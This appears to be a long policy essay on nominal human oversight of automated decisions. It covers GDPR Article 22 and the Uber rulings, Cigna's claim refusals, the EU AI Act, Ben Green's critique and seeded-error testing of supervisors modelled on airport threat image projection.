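A recruiter who expects far more blame for a bad override than credit for a good one will approve outputs she thinks are wrong. Some employers reportedly add a formal penalty. In November 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary expected its case managers to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage.

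If the report is accurate, those case managers could be competent and still have almost no power to correct the algorithm. More training would only have made them better at noticing patients they could not help.

Speed targets can discourage disagreement indirectly. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a medical director, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Day also said that speed affected raises and bonuses, and Cigna responded that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

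Day complained about the pace of work and did not say that Cigna punished her for overruling software. But pressure to work fast can have a similar effect. A doctor who spends five minutes on one doubtful refusal could have signed 250 others in that time at 1.2 seconds each. If her manager counts only the cases she clears, every doubt she follows up lowers her count. The Platform Work Directive's ban on retaliating against supervisors would not obviously help her, because her employer can say that it treats everyone who misses the target alike.

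### How a signature can remove a legal duty

An employer has another reason to keep a nominal supervisor if her signature changes which rules apply. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If "solely" is read literally, a company could avoid the article by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it.

Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, which they define as someone without whom no decision is made. Even someone who signs off as a matter of routine meets that definition.

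European data protection authorities anticipated the problem in their guidance on the article. Under the rule Zwenne (2022) quotes in lecture slides, a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews the automated recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision, provided the human's contribution is more than symbolic. A credit officer meets this test by considering an applicant's new job as well as the score, but not by only confirming that the score is below 620.

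Four Uber drivers tested the rule in court after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software had flagged the drivers using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then made the decisions under protocols that required them to consider other facts too. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this review was meaningful, according to the law firm De Clercq.

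In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted from the judgment by Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers. One of the chambers' barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer.

The court held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber closed his account, which made real human involvement sufficiently plausible.

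The interview is the most useful detail for an employer. A driver can explain a detour that looks like fraud on a map, so the person who speaks to him learns something missing from the software's data. A second reviewer who reads the same screen adds much less. Evidence of the review also matters, because Uber lost in the case of the three drivers partly for failing to show what its reviewers had done. According to Eurofound, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the judgment, and €584,000 in penalties followed.

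A much larger penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case. This differs from the failure in the 2023 ruling, where people had reviewed decisions but had done too little.

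Uber denies the findings and plans to appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

A signature may also affect whether people can find out how a decision was made. Article 15 of the GDPR gives them a right to meaningful information about automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) explains that scholars have long disagreed about whether this right covers every automated decision or only those within Article 22. If it covers only those, a company could escape both Article 22's restriction and the duty to explain by adding a reviewer. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this gap by treating a score as a decision when a lender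 relies heavily on it.

### Two ways to close the exit

California has tried to define the human's role more exactly. In September 2025, its privacy agency finalised rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, hiring and health care. Businesses that use it must tell people beforehand, answer their questions about it and often let them opt out. Those already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

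These duties do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved. To qualify, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds would not meet the review requirement.

The recruiter is a harder case. She understands the ranking, is allowed to change it, and analyses the top five CVs. Her employer may owe every applicant a notice, depending on whether the other 295 applications count as "relevant information". The definition sets no minimum time for review and does not protect her if she disagrees with the ranking.

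It also lets employers use their staff's competence to avoid other duties. An employer that trains its recruiters can cite their certificates as evidence that they know how to interpret the system's output, and argue that it therefore need not offer applicants an opt-out. Applicants then lose that choice, and they get a better review in return only if the training works.

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system that is high-risk under the EU's AI Act stays high-risk no matter who supervises it, so there is no incentive to add a human just to avoid that classification.

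| Rule | What a human's involvement can remove | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The restriction on solely automated decisions | Consider other relevant facts, with the authority and competence to change the decision |
| California's privacy rules | Duties to notify, explain and offer an opt-out | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
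| AI Act, high-risk category | Nothing, under the draft guidelines | Makes no difference to the category |

The guidelines do not appear to be final. The consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) still called them a draft in September. Bauer also describes them more narrowly, as keeping a system in the high-risk category if its supervisor cannot in fact overturn its output. On that reading, a company could still take its system out of the category by giving the supervisor that power. The Commission's reasoning does not support this, because the category depends on a tool's intended purpose, which is the same however much power the recruiter has.

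The Act itself has a smaller loophole in Article 6(3), which exempts some software that looks for deviations from earlier human decisions, provided it is not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". A school could use such a tool to check whether a teacher had marked one class more harshly than usual. The Act doesn't define "proper", so a company might try to meet the condition with just a signature. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

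### Ben Green's argument

If nominal oversight were only a matter of bad employers, better enforcement might be enough. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem lies in the policies themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly like this:

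1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong or unfair and to correct it.
2. People cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of human oversight nevertheless makes flawed or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, so governments adopt them.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the person overseeing it takes the blame, and the agency and the vendor escape it.

Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public and its representatives would then review this justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

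The first premise is partly true of the AI Act. Under Article 14, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, but the Act also regulates the system's data quality, accuracy and risk management, so a provider can't leave all of that to the recruiter.

The second premise, that people cannot perform this oversight, is too strong as a general claim. The radiologists who read knee scans made the results worse, but the endoscopists made them better, and the judges in Dane County did better than the risk score alone would have. Still, the supervisors in most of the experiments missed a large share of the errors. Bauer cites another knee-scan study, in which automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance. A weaker premise, that people often cannot perform this oversight under the conditions they are given, is easier to defend and is enough for most of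 Green's argument.

Employers could improve those conditions by allowing more time, using tested warnings, or having two people judge independently, but Cigna's documents suggest why an organisation might not want to. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor screening the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to refuse them.

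On those figures, real oversight would have cost more than the refusals saved, so the doctors' speed was part of the business case. A regulator that insisted on real oversight would probably not have got a better version of PxDx for the nerve test, because Cigna would have had no financial reason to run one. This supports Green, but it also suggests that a strictly enforced duty could do what he wants and stop some systems from being used.

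The third premise depends on what would have happened without the oversight policy. If lawmakers would have banned the algorithm, the promise of human supervision allowed something harmful into use. If they would have allowed it without a human supervisor, the policy may have helped a little or changed nothing. *State v. Loomis* seems to fit the first case, since the Wisconsin court accepted COMPAS partly because judges could depart from the score. But nobody can know how the court would have ruled if the score had been binding. The EU's approach is less open to the objection, because adding a human supervisor does not make a banned practice lawful or exempt a high-risk system from the rules.

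### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what Green describes in his fourth premise. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person working with a complex automated system can end up protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, although they had little control over it.

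One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in a situation that automation had left them little practice in handling. Public discussion focused heavily on the pilots' mistakes.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can be divided between the human supervisor and the company. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided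 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

She had clearly neglected her job, so she was not only a scapegoat. But the company had given one person a task at which people predictably fail, and it faced no criminal charge.

Blame doesn't always shift from a company to its employees. In the Amsterdam case and the Cigna lawsuit, the drivers and patients sued the companies, and the courts did not accept that an employee's involvement was enough to satisfy the law. The AI Act's fines also fall on organisations. Green's fourth premise is more convincing for people who hold a licence or can be prosecuted, such as doctors and drivers, and for blame outside court. ProPublica's article named three Cigna doctors and the former executive who had overseen the system's creation, and it reported how many claims each doctor had refused.

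### Dignity, appeals and removing the human

Green's critics can also object that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. Someone who loses their income may reasonably want to explain themselves to a human who has to listen. The fourth Uber driver had that chance, though he still lost his account.

This is a good argument for interviews and appeals, but it makes nominal oversight look worse. The patient with the vitamin deficiency received a letter signed by a doctor, which implied that a doctor had considered his case. Telling him that software had refused his claim would have shown him more respect and might have prompted him to appeal sooner.

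Appeals are also a weak substitute for checking decisions beforehand. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If 10,000 refusals were wrong, 5% of those patients appealed, and every appeal succeeded, 9,500 people would still have a bill they should not have had to pay.

Another objection is that removing an imperfect supervisor could be worse than keeping her. This may well be true if she catches some errors. She may notice a faulty update, or stop an absurd suspension before a driver loses a week's income. But removing a supervisor who approves everything would not change the system's accuracy, and Article 22 would then plainly apply, so the people affected might be better protected.

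Green wants the organisation to justify using the algorithm before it does so, rather than keep the algorithm and dismiss the supervisor. Article 27 of the AI Act is a small step in this direction. It requires public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score consumers, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to describe the oversight measures but doesn't have to show that they work.

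### What a training certificate proves after a mistake

A literacy duty could reduce nominal oversight by giving supervisors the knowledge to do more than sign off. It could also give employers better cover by making it easier to blame those supervisors. Suppose the applicant ranked 140th sues, and the employer produces a certificate showing that the recruiter had completed a course on automation bias. The employer can say that it did its part and that the recruiter ignored her training. Without the course, the recruiter could at least have answered that nobody had told her about automation bias.

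Other records point the opposite way:

| Record | What a lawyer could argue from it | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Training certificate | She knew the risk and approved the list anyway | The supervisor |
| Shortlists per day | Nobody could have read the applications | The employer |
| What followed her earlier overrides | She had learned not to disagree | The employer |
| Instructions that omit a known failure | Nobody warned her where to look | The provider |

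If an employer keeps only the first record, that record mainly protects the employer. Article 4 of the Act encourages roughly this kind of record-keeping, because a suitable course is often enough to comply. Article 26(2) is better designed because it also requires that supervisors have authority and support, and an employer that has to prove this must produce evidence about working conditions. But the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to record caseloads or what happens to supervisors who disagree.

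Training can help protect the recruiter from blame, even if it doesn't help her catch errors. If she has learned what proper supervision involves, she can recognise that 96 seconds per CV is too little time for it and tell her manager so in writing. The employer then knows about the problem and will find it harder to blame her later. This works only if she can object without serious consequences for herself.

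On its own, a literacy duty probably does more to make nominal oversight look credible than to reduce it. The duty becomes more useful when the file that documents a supervisor's AI literacy must also record her caseload, her power to change decisions, and her results on tests that expose nominal oversight.

### A model of penalties

Bauer examines when a financial penalty could show that human oversight is real. While an AI system works well, no one can see whether its supervisors are able to step in, and he calls records of training and staffing a "poor proxy" for that ability. A firm can buy the same training course whether its supervisors are capable or only nominal.

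His model concerns penalty clauses in contracts, so it doesn't cover regulators' fines or the discipline of individual supervisors. In the model, a firm sells work done by AI and claims that competent people oversee it. To make the claim believable, the firm promises to pay the client if the work fails. Capable firms can afford to promise a larger payment because they expect to fail less often. If the payment is large enough, clients can tell capable firms from the rest.

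How large it must be depends on how often a client can prove a failure. The smallest workable payment, as a multiple of the client's loss, is

1 / (θ(1 − s))

Here θ is the chance of proving a failure when the check is independent of the system, and s is the share of that chance lost because the check and the system rely on the same underlying AI model and make the same mistakes. If θ is 80% and s is zero, a client who stands to lose €100,000 needs a promise of €125,000. If shared mistakes reduce the chance of proof to 50%, the client needs a promise of €200,000.

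Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that far exceeds the loss. English courts ask whether it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer makes three main assumptions about what happens next:

- Firms write the largest penalty the law might allow. A court enforces it in full if it accepts that keeping people able to take over from the AI is a legitimate interest, and otherwise awards only the actual loss.
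- The court accepts that interest only if penalties of this kind would really distinguish capable firms from the others, given how much the market expects courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how easily a client can prove a failure.

Under these assumptions, expectations about the law can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, no promise distinguishes good firms from bad ones, so courts see no interest to protect and continue to award only the loss. In Bauer's example for England, expectations that start above 1.77 times the loss rise towards 4 times, and those that start below it fall back to 1. If insurers stop covering AI failures and firms' ability to pay stays below 1.77 times the loss for long enough, expectations fall and don't recover when the insurance is restored.

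Bauer checked the core of the mathematics with the proof-checking language Lean. The legal assumptions are less secure. He knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and he calibrated the figures from legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from data. The second assumption matters most. It requires judges to respond to how a whole market works, and they may not do so. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance firm.

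The idea is useful even if English courts never behave this way. If the penalty depends on results, a firm with nominal supervisors pays more than a firm with good ones, whereas both pay the same for a certificate. Suppose two firms each start with 50 errors, and one corrects 30 while the other corrects none. Clients can prove half of the errors left at each firm. At €1,000 per proven error, the first firm expects to pay €10,000 and the second €25,000.

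Such a penalty works only if someone can prove the errors. It should also apply to harmful overrides, or firms will tell supervisors to reject anything doubtful. It also requires a contract with the person who suffers the loss, and a job applicant rarely has one with the firm that ranked her. Even if the law gave applicants a similar claim, they seldom find out that they were wrongly rejected. If they could prove only one wrongful rejection in a hundred, the payment would have to be 100 times the loss.

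## Checking that supervisors can do the job

A penalty for missed errors works only if someone finds the errors, and most stay hidden. An employer can solve this by planting some errors itself and counting how many the supervisor catches. Many airports already test the staff who X-ray hand luggage this way. Within a few weeks, the recruiter's employer could learn how well she catches errors, which no certificate would show.

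### Certificates and catches

A certificate shows that a recruiter attended a course and perhaps passed a quiz. A record that she caught 16 of 20 wrong outputs and wrongly overruled 3 of 200 right ones would be evidence of how well she does the job. Neither Article 4 nor Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires such figures, so an inspector with little time will probably accept the certificate.

Proposals for checking compliance have the same weakness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts its suggested checks into controls, which cover procedures and documents, and tests, which measure how something performs. Five of its seven checks on technical robustness are tests, but all seven on human oversight are controls, including the one that assesses whether people are able to supervise the system and intervene. That ability seems like something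 to test, but an inspector who followed the scheme would check it only through procedures and documents.

The Act's requirements on human oversight, in Article 14, address AI-specific risks more often than its other requirements for high-risk systems do. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and found that only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI. The other 60 concerned processes or documents. In Article 14, 8 of the 12 requirements addressed such a risk, and the risks they drew from it include automation bias and supervisors' lack of skill.

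### How to run a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, someone hides known errors among real or realistic cases and measures how many the supervisor catches. For the ranking tool, it could work like this:

1. Choose errors that the tool plausibly makes, using the provider's instructions, complaints and past corrections. The tester might invent a strong applicant with a two-year gap and place her 140th. An unqualified applicant in first place would be too easy.
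2. Mix the errors into ordinary work at a known, low rate. The recruiter should know that tests happen, but not when.
3. Record which errors she catches and which right outputs she overrules. Without the second figure, someone who rejects everything gets full marks.
4. Show her the result immediately, including what she missed, and remove the planted error before it affects anyone.
5. Test her again later with new errors, and after any major change to the software.

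The test also needs to record which files she opened. Suppose she has time to read 20 randomly chosen applications from the 295 below the top five. Even if she judged every CV perfectly, she would catch the invented applicant only about 7% of the time, because she would rarely open that file. A course would not improve her catch rate, but more time or a better way of choosing which files to read would.

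### How many errors to plant

About 20 planted errors are enough to tell a supervisor who catches 50% from one who catches 80%. With fewer, luck matters too much:

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% supervisor passes | Chance that an 80% supervisor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 3% |

These figures assume that the errors are equally hard to catch and that catching one does not affect the next. If the recruiter checks 40 outputs a day and one of them is a planted error, the test takes four working weeks. Waiting for natural errors would be much slower, because with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, somebody would have to recheck about 2,000 outputs to find 20 errors.

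Twenty errors are too few to draw finer distinctions. A recruiter who catches 16 of them could have a true catch rate from about 58% to 92%. To show that a course had raised her rate from 50% to 80%, an employer would need to test her on around 40 errors before the course and 40 different ones after it, because chance affects both results.

Measuring false alarms requires a larger sample because they should be rarer. Over 200 correct outputs, a supervisor who wrongly overrules 1% makes about two harmful overrides, and one who wrongly overrules 5% makes about ten. The difference matters because it decided whether the supervisor in the break-even example reduced errors or added to them.

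### Airport screening as a legal model

Airports use a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if she sees a threat. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never see one.

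The law behind this is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU. The British text defines competency as "being able to demonstrate suitable knowledge and skills" and requires an evaluation of each screener every six months. Screeners must also spend at least six hours training and testing on images every six months, unless they do enough of their work on machines that project fake threats.

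The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) tightened the EU's certification rules from 1 January 2026. The contrast with the AI Act is striking:

| | Airport X-ray screener | Supervisor under Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Theory test or interview, practical test and standardised image test | "Necessary" competence and training, with no set test |
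| Later | Another image test, plus a check of practical performance | Nothing specified |
| Who certifies | The authority, or a body independent of employers and trainers | Nobody |
| After failing to recertify in time, normally three months | Loses the right to do the job | Nothing specified |

An authorised instructor may run the practical test, but the authority has to approve its content and evaluate the results.

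*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* also includes safeguards against some ways tests go wrong. The machine must not warn the screener that a fake threat is coming, and it must tell her afterwards whether she caught it, missed it or raised a false alarm. Only authorised people may manage the system, and the authority must regularly check that the images are realistic. EU law does not require every airport to use projection, but every screener who operates X-ray equipment has to pass the image test.

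Buser and colleagues examined whether the resulting scores reflect how well screeners catch real prohibited items. They used four years of data from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 projected threats. They also used nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better projection scores were more likely to catch the items in these tests. An earlier study by other researchers had found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

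Each screener had to see about 100 projected threats for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than chance. The images also had to be hard enough that the average screener missed more than one in ten. This is more than 20 threats because ranking colleagues of similar ability takes more data than telling a score of 50% from one of 80%.

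A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for deciding which group needs attention. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. If r is the reliability of a test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a test with 100 threats has a reliability of 0.7, a screener would need about 170 threats to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. At one planted error a day, the recruiter's employer would reach those numbers after roughly eight and eighteen months, assuming that recruiters differ from each other as much as screeners do. The employer could reasonably offer her more practice based on four weeks of evidence, but it should not dismiss her on that basis.

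### What override logs can and cannot show

An override log costs less than a test because the software can produce it automatically. It records what the system recommended, what the supervisor did and when. An employer can use it to find approvals that took two seconds, or a sudden rise in overrides after an update.

It cannot tell the employer whether the overrides were right, or what the supervisor missed. Here are two employers whose supervisors each overrule 1% of outputs:

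| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 120 | 1,000 |
| Corrective overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 30 | 910 |

Employers A and B each logged 100 overrides. Employer A has a good system and a supervisor who catches 75% of its errors, while Employer B has a bad system and a supervisor who catches 9%.

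To tell them apart, someone should judge a random sample of the approved cases without seeing the system's answer or the supervisor's. In a sample of 100, employer B would expect to find about nine errors, while employer A would most likely find none. Both should also check all 100 overrides, which is the easiest way to count the harmful ones. If a sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below three divided by the sample size, so 300 approvals with no errors would suggest a rate under 1%.

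Research has the same gap. Raees and Papangelis point out that many experiments report how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer, and that neither figure shows whether they were right to do so.

A log may not even establish that the supervisor could have stepped in. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a plain record of actions cannot establish this, however well an organisation protects it from tampering. The record would also have to show that someone had the authority to intervene at that moment and enough time to use it. This is a logical argument, and Janssen has yet to report results from a planned experiment with expert panels. For the recruiter, the extra entries could simply record whether she could change the list without permission and how long she had before the invitations went out.

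### Limiting the caseload

European airports limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a break or moves to another task. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found less support for this limit than one might expect. It probably came from older laboratory research on vigilance rather than from studies of baggage screening. In her laboratory experiment, screeners kept up their performance for an hour without a break. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners caught fewer threats over time only when they had to examine many images per minute.

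CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on aviation security, describes another study in which the catch rate began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload. It fell by only 2% at first, but then fell faster.

The pace of work therefore seems to matter at least as much as the length of a session. The figures for baggage screeners don't apply to a recruiter reading CVs, but her employer can work out a limit from how long the task takes. If she has to read the top five applications and 20 others, at three minutes each, a shortlist takes 75 minutes, so she can do at most six in an eight-hour day. Three minutes is a guess, and a seeded-error test at different speeds would give a better figure.

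### Deciding first, and second readers

Another option is to hide the AI's answer until the supervisor has recorded her own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few methods that improved people's reliance on AI in the experiments they reviewed, though most participants were novices.

Deciding first also makes the log much more useful. If the supervisor had the right answer and changed it to match a wrong output, the AI misled her. If she was wrong from the start, she may need more expertise in the job. An ordinary log shows the same approval in both cases. But deciding first takes longer, and because people tend to stick to their first answer, it could increase harmful overrides. It is also impractical for a recruiter with 300 applications, who might instead rank a random sample of 20 before seeing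 the AI's scores.

The reviewed experiments also found benefits from second opinions. How much a second reader helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Take two supervisors who each catch 50% of errors and wrongly overrule 5% of right outputs, with a system that gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong:

| Rule | Errors caught | Right outputs overruled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 50% | 5% | 72.5 |
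| Either one can overrule | 75% | 9.75% | about 105 |
| Both must agree to overrule | 25% | 0.25% | about 40 |

Letting either supervisor overrule the AI system catches the most errors but makes the results worse. Requiring both to agree before overruling it improves the results, even though each supervisor alone would make them worse. When looking for tumours, a hospital may still prefer to act on one reader's objection.

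The table assumes the two make mistakes independently. In practice, they will often miss the same difficult cases, even if neither sees the other's decision.

### Authority to suspend the system

A supervisor who can only overrule one output at a time is poorly equipped to deal with a failure of the whole system. Suppose the recruiter checks 40 yes/no decisions a day, catches half the errors and wrongly overrules 1% of correct outputs. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, she overrules about three outputs a week. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 30%, she overrules about six outputs a day and approves about six wrong ones.

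Her employer could let her pause the tool after four overrides in one day. By chance alone, she would reach four about once in 300 working days. After the faulty update, she would have a nearly 90% chance of reaching four on the first day. The pause would protect applicants from errors she would have missed. More training could only partly do this.

This is a calculation, not a trial result, and it assumes that management accepts the pauses. If each pause leads to an angry phone call, she may stop at three overrides.

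### The European standard and professional certificates

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, including the requirements for human oversight. A provider that follows such a standard can presume that its system meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. In May 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues described the standards as unfinished and at risk of delay.

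Even a finished standard would leave a gap, because the presumption of conformity covers requirements for the system, such as Article 14, but not the employer's duty under Article 26(2). The standard could still help employers if it required providers to build in a test mode, so that employers could plant errors without writing their own software.

Professional certificates are further advanced for auditors than for supervisors. Buscemi and colleagues take several of their checks from a manual on auditing AI by ISACA, an association of technology auditors. Someone who knows that manual can examine an organisation's controls, but may be unable to spot a wrongly ranked applicant. A general certificate for AI supervisors would have a similar problem, because the errors a radiologist must catch have almost nothing in common with those a credit officer must catch. Airport screeners in Lisbon and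 Vienna can take much the same test because they look for the same objects, such as knives. Certification would make more sense for one task, such as reading mammograms with AI, and it would have to expire, as American mammography qualifications do when radiologists get out of practice.

### Objections to planting errors

Small deployers can object that they don't have enough cases. A firm that fills four vacancies a year and plants one error in each shortlist would need five years to reach 20 errors. It could test its recruiter on old applications instead. With 20 wrong outputs and 60 right ones, at three minutes each, the test would take four hours. The recruiter would be unusually alert, so she would do better than in her normal work, but the employer would still find out if she caught only five of the errors.

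Preparing the cases takes most of the work, but the provider could prepare one set for all its customers. If a set takes 40 hours to prepare and 200 customers use it, that is 12 minutes of work per customer. However, the provider has a reason to choose errors that are easy to spot, so an authority or an independent tester should approve the set.

Supervisors may also learn to recognise the test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated about a third of projected images as looking artificial or showing an unrealistic situation. A screener could score well by looking for odd edges instead of guns. The link with covert tests suggests that the scores still have some value. Employers can reduce the problem by regularly replacing the test errors and by occasionally sending a complete fictitious application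 through the normal process.

Seeded-error tests also affect staff privacy, because they record an identifiable person's mistakes, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. An employer should tell supervisors what it records, restrict who sees individual results and set a date for deleting them. If the employer used an AI system to evaluate supervisors' performance, that system would normally be high-risk too under Annex III, and the employer would need a competent supervisor for it.

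The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a real person. At airports, a screener who spots a fake gun learns at once that it was fake and has to examine the same bag again without it. An employer can plant invented applicants without changing how real applicants are ranked. The software should remove the invented applicant before anyone sends invitations and give the place to the next real applicant. A hospital could add an old scan with a known result to a radiologist's list, provided the system reveals the test before she phones the ward. It should run false-alarm tests in a simulator, not in a working intensive care unit, where they would take nurses away from real patients.
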